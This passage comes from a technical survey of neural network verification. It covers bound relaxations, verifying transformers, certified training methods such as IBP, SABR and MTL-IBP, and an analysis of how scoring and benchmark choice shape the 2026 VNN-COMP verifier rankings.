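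Complete clipping should matter more for images. If 3,072 pixels have equal weights in a constraint that passes through the centre of the box, every pixel can still reach either end of its range because the others can compensate. Relaxed clipping then leaves the box unchanged, even though the constraint excludes half of it.

*Clip-and-Verify* reports up to 96 per cent fewer cases, which is its best result across all benchmarks, not an average for CIFAR-10. Kaulen and colleagues cite the developers' figure for networks that certify a controller's stability, where clipping cut both problem size and running time by more than 50 per cent. Clipping has been part of α,β-CROWN since 2025.

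### What "scales" means

The table shows why it can be misleading to measure verifiers' progress by the number of parameters in the largest network they can handle, as papers often do. The last column gives α,β-CROWN's results from the 2026 competition, except in the OVAL row, where it gives β-CROWN's result from 2021.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that may change | Radius | Instances solved |
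|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,305 | 5 | Ranges set by each property | 186 of 186 |
| OVAL, CIFAR-10 | 55,000–215,000 | 3,072 | Differs by image | 295 of 300 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
| Residual, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 1/255 | 160 of 200 |
| Residual, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 1/255 | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | Set by each property | 18 of 18 |

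VGG-16, a classifier for full-size photographs, has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers. Even so, α,β-CROWN solved every VGG-16 instance but left more than a third of the transformer instances undecided.

The number of inputs that may change explains much of this. Some VGG-16 properties let only one pixel vary. The network's first layer has 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels and produces about 3.2 million values, but one pixel affects only 9 × 64 = 576 of them, and the rest are constant. The change spreads in later layers, but a small disturbance in one place leaves most neurons stable, so the verifier has few cases to consider.

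α,β-CROWN solved 15 of the 18 instances in less than 27 seconds each. The other three took between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds, close to the limit of 20 minutes if every instance has the same one. Vibecheck solved only one of those three, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT solved none. The hard instances presumably allow many more pixels to change. "Verified VGG-16" could therefore describe either a proof about one pixel or a proof about the whole image, which are very different achievements.

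The number of inputs alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify either. The TinyImageNet network has three times as many inputs as the CIFAR-100 networks and a similar number of parameters, yet α,β-CROWN solved more of its instances. Differences in training and image selection may explain this, since training also had a large effect on solving time for the MNIST networks. A claim that a verifier scales is hard to interpret without at least the radius and the number of inputs that may change.

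### Transformers and language

Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, are harder to verify than ReLU networks of the same size. Attention, their central operation, has two steps that are not piecewise linear. It multiplies computed values by one another and applies softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

For a product xy with both factors between −1 and 1, the best linear lower bounds together give −1 at x = y = 0, where the true product is 0. Splitting the range of x at 0 halves the largest error. Further splits reduce it again, but no finite number makes the product exactly linear, whereas a ReLU is linear on each side of a single split at 0. α,β-CROWN uses an extension called GenBaB to choose splits for functions like xy.

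The transformer benchmark is correspondingly small. Its two networks have two or three layers and three attention heads (parts that compute attention in parallel), and they classify about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The smallest model in the paper that introduced vision transformers has 86 million parameters, more than 1,000 times as many as either benchmark network. The benchmark's developers also replaced the usual layer normalisation, which rescales values separately for each input, with batch normalisation, which uses fixed scaling factors after training.

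With 100 seconds per instance, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 instances, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70 and NeuralSAT 63. ACT reported that all 200 hold and took about a second for each. That would be a major advance if correct, but the benchmark cannot confirm it because its developers removed images for which an attack had found a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues warn that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. Brix and colleagues report such a fault in Marabou's 2024 version, which could wrongly find no counterexample on these networks. The 123 proofs by α,β-CROWN are therefore better evidence of what current verifiers can do.

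Researchers verifying language systems have mostly not verified the language model itself. The competition's safeNLP benchmark, for example, tests classifiers that detect when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, or is seeking medical advice. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which are the input to the classifier being verified. This classifier has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and about 4,000 parameters.

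To create a property, the developers reword a sentence in several ways, convert every version into numbers and take the smallest box that contains the results. The verifier must show that the classifier gives the right answer throughout the box. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 1,080 instances, of which 418 hold and 662 are violated. A proof covers the listed rewordings, but another paraphrase may fall outside the box. A violation may occur at a point that corresponds to no sentence.

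Researchers have started to work on verifying language models. The NeuralSAT developers' *ZonoGPT* (2026) proposes a way to represent sets of values inside large GPT models. None of the benchmarks Ladner and colleagues describe involves a network that generates text.

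## CIFAR-10 networks trained to be certified

Researchers can prove more about an image classifier by using a faster verifier or by training the classifier so that proofs about it are easy to find. Wong and Kolter used the second approach, called certified training, for MNIST. It has also produced the CIFAR-10 networks with the highest certified accuracies.

### Why other networks resist certification

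Attacks easily fool an ordinarily trained network, so few of its predictions can be certified at a useful radius. Adversarial training makes a network much harder to attack, but usually no easier to verify. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained CNN7 on adversarial examples. CNN7 is the usual test network in this field and has seven layers and roughly 230,000 ReLUs. The trained network classified 88.67 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and at a radius of 2/255 it withstood a strong attack on 72.41 per cent. A branch-and-bound verifier spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of the first ten images and certified none.

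Mao and colleagues record this as a certified accuracy of about zero. Ten images are a small sample, since a network with a certified accuracy of 20 per cent would fail on all ten about one time in nine. Still, the network's certified accuracy is clearly far below 72 per cent.

Errors in the bounds grow from layer to layer. Suppose each neuron adds up 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. Interval arithmetic assumes that all 100 inputs move in the worst direction at once, so each layer makes the ranges ten times wider. Ignoring the ReLUs, a radius of 2/255 grows to about 784 after five layers. In the real network most of these changes cancel, but neither ordinary nor adversarial training rewards weights that let a verifier prove this. Linear bounds track some of the cancellation but lose accuracy at every unstable neuron.

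### Training on interval bounds

Gowal and colleagues introduced interval bound propagation (IBP) as a training method in 2018. It uses the crudest bounds available. If a layer's inputs lie within r of a centre c, the values it passes to its ReLUs have

centre Wc + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Applying the ReLU to both ends of each range gives the inputs to the next layer. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

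The last layer gives a lower bound on the margin by which the correct class beats each other class. Using these margins in the training loss, as Wong and Kolter did with theirs, gives the verified loss, Lᵥₑᵣ. With only two classes and a margin of at least m, it is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The full IBP loss is

κ · L(clean image) + (1 − κ) · Lᵥₑᵣ.

According to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026), the original method phased in the verified loss over hundreds of passes through the training data, as κ fell from 1 to 0 and the radius grew from 0 to its final value. Starting at the full radius made training unstable.

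Such loose bounds can work because training adapts the weights to them. For example, a network without ReLUs might take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, between −1 and 1, compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and then add the results. The output is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but interval bounds give −4 to 4. A network that computes 2x₁ directly has the same output and exact interval bounds, so the verified loss favours it.

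Mao and colleagues measure this with propagation tightness, the width of the best possible output range divided by the width of the range computed with intervals. It is 0.5 for the first network and 1 for the second. According to *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023), IBP training raises this ratio, and raises it more for larger boxes. The higher ratio severely restricts which weights the network can use. The results improved with wider networks but not with deeper ones.

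The restriction lowers accuracy. CNN7 classifies 91.27 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly with ordinary training. Mao and colleagues got 67.49 per cent with IBP training at 2/255, and a certified accuracy of 55.99 per cent.

### Mixing bounds with attacks

The verified loss overestimates the worst case in the box, and the loss at an adversarial example underestimates it. Newer methods combine the two.

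SABR, published in 2023, applies interval bounds to a smaller box. It runs a PGD attack to find a damaging input x*, then computes the verified loss over

all x with ‖x − x*‖∞ ≤ τε,

where τ is between 0 and 1 and the small box stays inside the full one. Setting τ to 1 gives IBP, and setting it to 0 gives adversarial training. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR also shrinks the intervals before each ReLU by a constant factor.

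MTL-IBP, published in 2024, keeps the full box and averages the two losses:

α · Lᵥₑᵣ + (1 − α) · Lₐₜₜₐ꜀ₖ.

Suppose there are two classes and the smallest margin anywhere in the box is 0.8. The attack finds a point with a margin of 1, while the interval bounds only guarantee a margin of at least −1. The true worst-case loss is 0.37, the attack loss is 0.31 and the verified loss is 1.31. An α of 0.06 gives almost exactly the true worst-case loss. In practice nobody knows that loss, so researchers choose α by trial and error.

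Neither loss is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst case. That does not weaken the final guarantee, because a sound verifier checks the finished network separately. It does make the verifier's job harder. Kaulen and colleagues retrained CIFAR-10 networks for 2/255 with published settings and certified them using a single pass of CROWN:

| Training | Certified by CROWN alone | Accuracy under attack |
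|---|---|---|
| IBP | 53.21% | 57.50% |
| SABR | 46.29% | 64.06% |
| MTL-IBP | 50.09% | 68.76% |

By this measure, both newer methods are worse than IBP. They outperform it only when the networks are verified with branch and bound, which gave the original SABR network a certified accuracy of 62.84 per cent. Certified training therefore still depends on the verifiers described in the previous section.

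### The paradox of tighter relaxations

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) tested the expectation that training on bounds tighter than interval bounds works better, using each of five relaxations both to train a network and to certify it. They measured each relaxation's tightness by how many images it certified, across a range of radii, on one MNIST network trained in the ordinary way.

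| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified, MNIST at 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| Symbolic intervals | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN for the outputs, intervals elsewhere | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Linear bounds with parallel lines | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | Out of memory |

The loosest relaxation gave the best network on both datasets and in three of the four other comparisons, which used different networks and datasets. In the fourth, the combination of CROWN and interval bounds was better by 0.7 percentage points.

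A strictly tighter relaxation certifies every image that intervals certify on the same network. The best network for the tighter relaxation must therefore be at least as good as the best one interval training could find, so the bounds themselves cannot be the problem. Jovanović and colleagues state this as a theorem and conclude that gradient descent fails to find the better networks. They propose two reasons for this failure.

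One is that some bounds jump as the weights change. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

y = ReLU(x + w) + 1,

where training can adjust w. For any w between −1 and 1, the true minimum of y is 1. CROWN chooses the slope of its lower line by the area rule. If w is 0 or less, the slope is 0 and the bound is 1, which is exact. If w is slightly above 0, the slope becomes 1 and the bound drops to w, so it falls suddenly from 1 to almost 0. The gradient on one side of the jump gives no warning of it.

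The other proposed reason is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bounds are as functions of the weights. The upper line of a linear relaxation has slope u/(u − l), and both l and u depend on the weights of earlier layers, so the bounds become ratios of polynomials whose degree multiplies from layer to layer. When the first layer's weights move along a straight line, the degree for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons can reach 60,000 with CROWN, compared with 1 with intervals.

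Every relaxation in the table except intervals has at least one of these faults, which fits the explanation but doesn't show how much each fault matters. Jovanović and colleagues tested the explanation more directly on MNIST by loosening the intervals. Widening both ends of every interval by 1 before each ReLU gave a certified accuracy of 80.0 per cent. A second version widened them by a varying amount of at most 1, which jumped back to 0 at regular points. With few jumps, certified accuracy reached 81.8 per cent, so the tighter bounds helped. With jumps a thousand times as frequent, it fell to 57.0 per cent. However, the frequent jumps also made the bounds about a thousand times steeper between jumps, so the jumps may not have been the only cause. They ran no similar test for sensitivity.

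They also modified the relaxations to remove one fault at a time. This often made another property worse, and none of the modified versions beat intervals.

Lee and colleagues (2021) instead attributed the problem to loss surfaces that are not smooth enough, but Jovanović and colleagues object that this theory assumes a kind of continuity that CROWN lacks. Balauca and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the problem by smoothing the loss with Gaussian noise. Mao and colleagues, who include Balauca, still found that intervals were the most effective relaxation for training.

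CROWN-IBP uses CROWN bounds for the outputs early in training and gradually replaces them with interval bounds. With careful tuning at radius 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues used it to reach a clean accuracy of 76.33 per cent and a certified accuracy of 60.94 per cent, both about five points higher than with IBP. The best settings at this radius kept more of the CROWN bounds until the end of training, whereas those at 8/255 removed them almost completely. The paradox may therefore be mainly a problem at large radii, the only ones Jovanović and colleagues used in their main comparison.

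### How much earlier comparisons depended on tuning

Papers on certified training often copied the results of older methods from the original publications, even when those used different training schedules, verifiers and time limits. Mao and colleagues reimplemented the main methods in one program and tuned them all systematically. The older methods gained the most:

| CIFAR-10 radius | IBP, published | IBP, retuned | MTL-IBP, published | MTL-IBP, retuned |
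|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 52.85% | 55.99% | 63.24% | 64.41% |
| 8/255 | 34.97% | 35.28% | 35.44% | 35.41% |

At 2/255, the newer method's lead in certified accuracy shrank from 10.4 to 8.4 points. At 8/255, it shrank from 0.47 to 0.13 points, which is too small to be meaningful because the standard deviation was as much as half a point when Kaulen and colleagues trained networks three times with different random seeds.

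Mao and colleagues also found programming errors. Batch normalisation rescales a network's values using statistics from the current batch of images. Some implementations changed these statistics between computing the clean loss and the attack loss, so the two losses were computed on slightly different networks.

The methods also mostly succeed and fail on the same images, which their separate scores don't show. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, six methods all certified the same 9,180 of the 10,000 test images and all failed to certify another 452, so their results differed on only 368. If their failures had been independent, at least one method would have certified almost every image.

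Kaulen and colleagues criticise this comparison because Mao and colleagues tuned each method for a single balance between clean and certified accuracy, often lowering clean accuracy. A method can look better simply because its developers chose a different balance. Kaulen and colleagues instead searched for each method's Pareto front, the set of networks that no other network from the search beats on one measure without losing on the other. They ran 300 trials per method for each dataset and radius. For CROWN-IBP at 2/255, this raised clean accuracy from 67.60 to 76.33 per cent and certified accuracy from 57.11 to 60.94 per cent; the higher figures are the ones given above.

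Even these results are too optimistic, because Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on the test images, as is common in the field. When they chose settings on held-out training images instead, every method did worse at 2/255. Holding out a fifth of the training images may also have left less data for training, which could explain part of the drop.

### Current accuracies

The first four rows below give examples from the Pareto fronts of Kaulen and colleagues. The last row gives networks from the 2026 verifier competition. All the networks use CNN7.

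| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 71.40% | 55.54% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% | 60.94% | 52.47% | 34.41% |
| SABR | 81.96% | 64.11% | 54.93% | 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 64.54% | 54.18% | 35.27% |
| MTL-IBP, competition networks | 83.54% | 66.04% | 57.19% | 35.49% |

At 2/255, both clean and certified accuracy have improved greatly. At 8/255, certified accuracy has barely moved since 2021, when an IBP network reached 34.97 per cent. Clean accuracy has risen by about eight points over the same period, so certified training now sacrifices less of it.

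Networks trained only to resist attacks may still be more robust than those trained to be certified. The best ones that Mao and colleagues tested withstood attacks on 72.42 per cent of images at 2/255, with a clean accuracy of 89.18 per cent, and on 42.48 per cent at 8/255, with a clean accuracy of 78.95 per cent. The figures under attack are only upper limits on robust accuracy.

Two papers from 2026 improve certified training with distillation, in which a network learns partly by imitating another one. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* uses a teacher trained to resist attacks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports higher certified accuracy than earlier ReLU networks at both CIFAR-10 radii, though the first paper's method generally has higher clean accuracy.

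SortNet, a different kind of network, has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255. It is designed so that no class score can change by more than the largest change to any input. If the correct class leads by more than 2ε, changing each input by at most ε cannot let another class overtake it, and the proof needs no branch and bound. For larger networks, randomised smoothing offers a probabilistic guarantee but requires extra computation for every prediction.

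### When the verifier runs out of time

The competition networks in the table come from the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, which Konstantin Kaulen proposed for 2026. Ladner and colleagues describe its six networks, all trained with MTL-IBP. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column is the certified accuracy plus the share of images that timed out, which is the highest robust accuracy the network could have.

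| Dataset and radius | Network | Clean | Certified | Timeouts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
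| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out after 1,000 seconds without a verdict. Together, these timed-out runs took more than 830 hours.

The first two rows show how the time limit can affect a comparison of robustness. The standard network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide network's, but it also has more known failures. It misclassifies an image or has a known counterexample in 27.38 per cent of cases, compared with 25.39 per cent for the wide network.

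The answer depends on the images that timed out. If a share p of them is robust, and this share is the same for both networks, the wide network is more robust when

60.28 + 14.33p > 66.04 + 6.58p,

which requires p to be above about 0.74. A faster verifier could therefore reverse the ranking without any change to either network. At 8/255, no shared value of p would reverse it, because the two networks have almost the same number of timeouts.

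The competition used 60 of the 60,000 instances. Kaulen drew ten from each network: two that had taken up to 10 seconds, two that had taken 10 to 100 seconds, three that had taken 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that had timed out. The competition's time limits averaged six minutes per instance.

| Tool | Proved | Counterexamples | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 63.3% |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 55.0% |
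| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 33.3% |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 26.7% |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 18.3% |
| n2v | 0 | 4 | 6.7% |
| NNV | 0 | 3 | 5.0% |

SuperSimple found as many counterexamples as the best tools but did not prove any instance robust, so the benchmark mainly separates tools by how well they prove robustness. Together, the tools proved 27 instances robust, found violations in 12 and left 21 undecided.

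The individual verdicts are consistent with each network's instances being sorted from the quickest to those that timed out. If so, the tools resolved three of the 18 earlier timeouts, and all three were violations. Vibecheck found each counterexample in less than nine seconds, and α,β-CROWN found two of them in under 30 seconds, although it had previously spent 1,000 seconds on each without an answer. Some timeouts thus seem to come from weak attacks, not from proofs that take too long. Three cases are too few to estimate p, but they are a reason not to assume that most of the undecided images are robust.

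Kaulen and colleagues doubt that long time limits are worthwhile when comparing training methods. Reducing the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds left their CIFAR-10 Pareto fronts unchanged and, for the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, cut the total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours. They want researchers to train networks that can be verified quickly, and by that standard the wide network's many timeouts are a disadvantage, even if it is the more robust of the two. But their test of shorter limits compared networks of the same size. They warn that the 300-second limit in a separate experiment, which compared different architectures, may have favoured the smaller networks.

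## The verifier competition and what its rankings measure

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs verifiers from many research groups on the same instances and ranks them by a single score. According to its website, the competition grew out of a 2019 workshop and has taken place every year since 2020. In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools, and the organisers ran them on 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances in total. ACAS Xu is one of the 30, and several others use MNIST or CIFAR-10 networks.

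A tool can rank highly because it is good at proving properties, has a strong attack, or accepts many kinds of network. The published results are detailed enough to separate some of these effects.

### How the competition works

Researchers and companies propose the benchmarks, and the teams that have entered tools vote on them. A benchmark counts towards the main ranking, called the regular track, if at least half of the teams vote for it. A single vote is enough for a separate extended track. In 2026, 24 benchmarks made the regular track and six the extended one. There is little sign that teams use their votes to keep hard benchmarks out, as the regular track included a set of traffic-sign networks on which only three tools solved anything.

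All networks come in ONNX, a standard file format, and all properties in VNN-LIB. Each team chooses one of three rented cloud machines that cost about the same. One has 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU, and the other two have a GPU and either 8 or 32 cores. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools used the 32-core GPU machine, and the other three used the machine without a GPU. The organisers run every tool with scripts its developers supply.

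For each benchmark, the organisers calculate

points = 10 × correct answers − 150 × wrong answers,

score = 100 × points / (the most points any tool earned on that benchmark).

A timeout or an answer of "unknown" scores zero, and a negative total counts as zero. A tool's final score is the sum of its scores on all benchmarks, so the maximum in the 2026 regular track was 2,400. Under this scoring, guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than 94 per cent of the time, assuming the organisers catch every wrong guess.

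The competition no longer gives a time bonus, according to Kaulen and colleagues' report on the 2025 edition, so an answer after one second counts the same as one just before the time limit.

### The 2026 ranking

Ladner and colleagues give these results for the regular track, which had 3,373 instances:

| Place | Tool | Score | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
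| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 |

Bright solved more instances than NNV and CORA but finished behind both. It supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, so its developers entered it in 11 of the 24 benchmarks. On those 11, Bright scored 1,000 points in total and PyRAT 995. PyRAT finished four places higher because it also scored on the other 13. Someone who only wants to verify an ordinary ReLU classifier might therefore do just as well with Bright as with PyRAT.

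A tool's rank can also change even if its code doesn't. NeuralSAT came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026, yet the two competition reports list the same version of its code. Unless the repeated version is a copying error, NeuralSAT fell because Vibecheck entered, PyRAT improved or the benchmarks changed. PyRAT's developers had switched from the machine without a GPU to one with a GPU.

### How much one instance is worth

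Normalising each benchmark to 100 points gives every benchmark the same weight, regardless of how many instances it has. The cersyve benchmark has 12 instances about networks that certify the safety of control systems, and safeNLP has 1,080 about small sentence classifiers. The best tools solved both sets completely, so a correct answer was worth 8.3 points on cersyve and 0.09 points on safeNLP. PyRAT lost 8.3 points for missing one cersyve instance and 3.1 points for missing 33 safeNLP instances.

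The competition has good reason to normalise, because SafeNLP supplies almost a third of the instances in the regular track, and a plain count would give its tiny classifiers nearly eight times their present weight. But no weighting is obviously right, and the ranking can depend on the choice. When Kaulen and colleagues applied an alternative scoring scheme to the 2025 results, NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place.

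A score of 100 means that no other tool earned more points, even if much of the benchmark remains unsolved. α,β-CROWN scored 100 on the Challenging Certified Training set by solving 38 of its 60 instances. Because scores are relative to the top tool's, one entrant can change everyone else's score. On the vision transformers, ACT's implausible 200 out of 200 reduced α,β-CROWN's score from 100 to 61.5.

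A few benchmarks decided first place. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved every instance of ten regular benchmarks and tied on three more. α,β-CROWN won by 65 points, 39 of them from the traffic-sign set, which has only 45 instances. The networks in this set are unusual because they are binarised. Their activations jump between −1 and 1 and are flat everywhere else, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and an ordinary gradient attack has no direction to follow. No tool proved any instance, so the 39-point lead came from counterexamples, of which α,β-CROWN found 36, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one.

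The penalty for wrong answers decided third place. NeuralSAT answered 963 safeNLP instances correctly, which would have earned it 89 points. The organisers counted another 86 of its answers as wrong, so its total was 9,630 − 12,900 = −3,270, which gave it a score of zero. If it had answered "unknown" on those 86 instances, it would have finished about one point ahead of PyRAT.

### Finding counterexamples and finding proofs

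A counterexample earns the same ten points as a proof, although it is often much easier to find. The effect of this scoring is clearest on a benchmark from the developers of CORA. It has nine networks, three each for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. All nine have seven layers of 250 ReLUs. For each dataset, one network was trained in the ordinary way, one with IBP and one with another method meant to make verification easier. Each of the 180 instances has a 30-second limit.

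| Tool | Proved | Counterexamples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 25 | 127 | 100.0 |
| Vibecheck | 25 | 127 | 100.0 |
| SuperSimple | 21 | 126 | 96.7 |
| CORA | 21 | 119 | 92.1 |
| NNV | 0 | 104 | 68.4 |
| nnenum | 21 | 1 | 14.5 |

NNV proved no instances but scored almost five times as much as nnenum, which proved 21 of the 25 instances that any tool could prove. The ranking is therefore almost useless for comparing the tools' ability to prove instances.

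SuperSimple did almost as well as the winners. Konstantin Kaulen wrote it as a baseline that anyone can run without special knowledge. It tries an attack and then CROWN bounds, but never splits. Kaulen wanted it to reveal benchmarks that have become too easy to help compare better tools. One example is MalBeWare, a set of malware classifiers, where SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances.

On the CORA benchmark, the best tools left 28 of the 180 instances undecided, yet they decided only five more than SuperSimple, the baseline. Most of the instances are easy enough for SuperSimple, and most of the others are too hard for any of the tools.

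Over the whole regular track, SuperSimple's simple attack found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 per cent as many as the best tool, α,β-CROWN, which found 1,182. Its simple bounds proved 544 instances, 27 per cent as many as α,β-CROWN's 1,982. SuperSimple ran without a GPU, so slower hardware may explain some of the missing proofs. Still, the number of proofs is a much better measure than the total score of what years of work on branch and bound have achieved.

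### Who chooses the instances

The gap in scores between a simple tool and a good one also depends on which instances the benchmark's developers keep. The α,β-CROWN team removed every CIFAR-100 image that plain CROWN could prove robust. SuperSimple then proved none of the 200 instances, found 33 counterexamples, and scored 21. α,β-CROWN proved 127, also found 33 counterexamples, and scored 100.

If the team had also kept 100 of the easy images, and both tools could prove them in time, SuperSimple would have solved 133 instances and α,β-CROWN 260. SuperSimple's score would then have been 51, even though neither tool would be any better or worse. The filter is reasonable for comparing strong verifiers, because easy images don't help distinguish between them. But it makes the results a poor guide to how often a simple method is enough in practice. The share of instances solved is also not the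 network's certified accuracy.

Other developers filter in the opposite direction. The ml4acopf benchmark uses networks that predict how to run an electricity grid, and its developers chose the size of the input changes and the permitted error so that a simple PGD attack would not easily succeed. SuperSimple found no counterexamples on this benchmark, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each found six.

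The team behind the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, but the results suggest that the tool did not win because of them. It scored 100 on each of the other 17. On its own team's seven, it scored a total of 644 points, while Vibecheck scored 646. The choice of benchmarks may have hurt lower-ranked tools, however. PyRAT averaged 84 points on the 17 benchmarks from other groups and 54 on these seven.

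### Making old instances harder

Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University modify existing networks instead of collecting new ones. Their program, ReluSplitter, adds unstable neurons to a network without changing the function it computes. They argue that many existing instances are now too easy or too hard to tell modern verifiers apart.

A small example shows how such a rewriting can work. Suppose a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is stable, and its output is exactly z. But it is also true that

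z = ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2,

so two new neurons can replace the old one. Both are unstable, because z − 2 and 2 − z each range from −1 to 1. At z = 2, the triangle relaxation lets each new neuron output anything from 0 to 0.5, so the verifier has to allow any result between 1.5 and 2.5. With the original neuron, it knew that the result was exactly 2. A split at z = 2 removes the error, but a verifier facing many such pairs has many more splits to make.

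The original instances in the 2026 benchmark come from ACAS Xu, a set of fully connected MNIST networks and two CIFAR-10 sets. The rewritten versions have a time limit three times as long.

| Tool | Proved | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 96 | 24 |
| Vibecheck | 96 | 24 |
| ACT | 90 | 18 |
| NeuralSAT | 84 | 24 |
| PyRAT | 70 | 24 |
| Bright | 58 | 24 |
| NNV | 51 | 6 |
| SuperSimple | 28 | 24 |
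| n2v | 9 | 24 |

Seven of the nine tools found all 24 violations. This makes sense because an attack needs only the function and its gradient, and the rewriting doesn't significantly change either. The number of proofs ranges from 9 to 96, so, unlike the CORA benchmark, this one separates tools mainly by their ability to prove properties. But the published totals combine original and rewritten instances, so they don't show how much difficulty the rewriting added. The two leading tools also solved every instance, and Li and Nguyen would have to destabilise more neurons to separate them.

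### Tools that solve different instances

A ranking by total score can hide a tool that does poorly overall but solves instances that no other tool can solve. König examined this as part of a wider criticism of how researchers test verifiers. They often test a new method on only a few networks, sometimes created just for that test, and don't explain why they chose the older tools they compare it with. Researchers can then claim that each of several methods is the best without anyone having compared them directly.

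König's own tests ran eight complete verifiers, all with default settings, on 41 MNIST and 38 CIFAR-10 networks. They took about one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time.

Besides counting solved instances, König used two measures from the study of teams. Let s(V) be the number of instances that at least one verifier in a set V can solve. The marginal contribution of a verifier v is

s(V) − s(V without v),

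the number of instances that only v can solve. The Shapley value is the average number of instances that v adds when the verifiers join the set one at a time, taken over every possible order.

Suppose tools A and B solve the same 100 instances and tool C solves 10 different ones. A and B each have a marginal contribution of zero, because either can replace the other, and C has one of 10. A and B therefore get no credit, although a user needs one of them to solve the 100 instances. The Shapley values are 50, 50 and 10, because A and B each get half the credit for the instances they both solve.

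The table gives König's results for the GPU-based verifiers on ReLU networks, with 2,500 instances per dataset, a radius of 0.012 and a one-hour time limit. MN-BaB is a branch-and-bound verifier that uses joint constraints on several neurons.

| Dataset | Verifier | Solved | Solved by no other | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | α,β-CROWN | 2,247 | 0 | 966 |
| MNIST | MN-BaB | 2,103 | 18 | 903 |
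| MNIST | BaDNB | 1,188 | 8 | 440 |
| CIFAR-10 | BaDNB | 2,332 | 250 | 1,066 |
| CIFAR-10 | α,β-CROWN | 1,828 | 7 | 693 |
| CIFAR-10 | MN-BaB | 1,639 | 20 | 604 |

α,β-CROWN solved the most MNIST instances, but at least one of the other two tools also solved each of them. BaDNB was last on MNIST and first on CIFAR-10, where it alone solved 250 instances.

These differences reflect the tools' algorithms less than they seem to. BaDNB failed on many MNIST networks because it did not support their structure or for other technical reasons, and the other two tools returned mostly unexplained errors on CIFAR-10 networks. Of the 2,364 CIFAR-10 instances that at least one of the three solved, 2,262 were violations. The CIFAR-10 results therefore mainly measure attack performance and software compatibility. For a user who needs an answer, though, a tool that cannot read the file is no better than one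 that fails because of loose bounds.

Running two tools for half the time each can solve more instances than running one for the full time. On the CIFAR-10 networks, two verifiers without GPU support, Neurify and VeriNet, solved 915 and 841 instances with an hour each. With half an hour each, they solved 963 between them. The best choice of tool can also change with the radius. On MNIST, most of the other CPU-based tools clearly beat Marabou at small radii, but Marabou matched or beat them at large ones.

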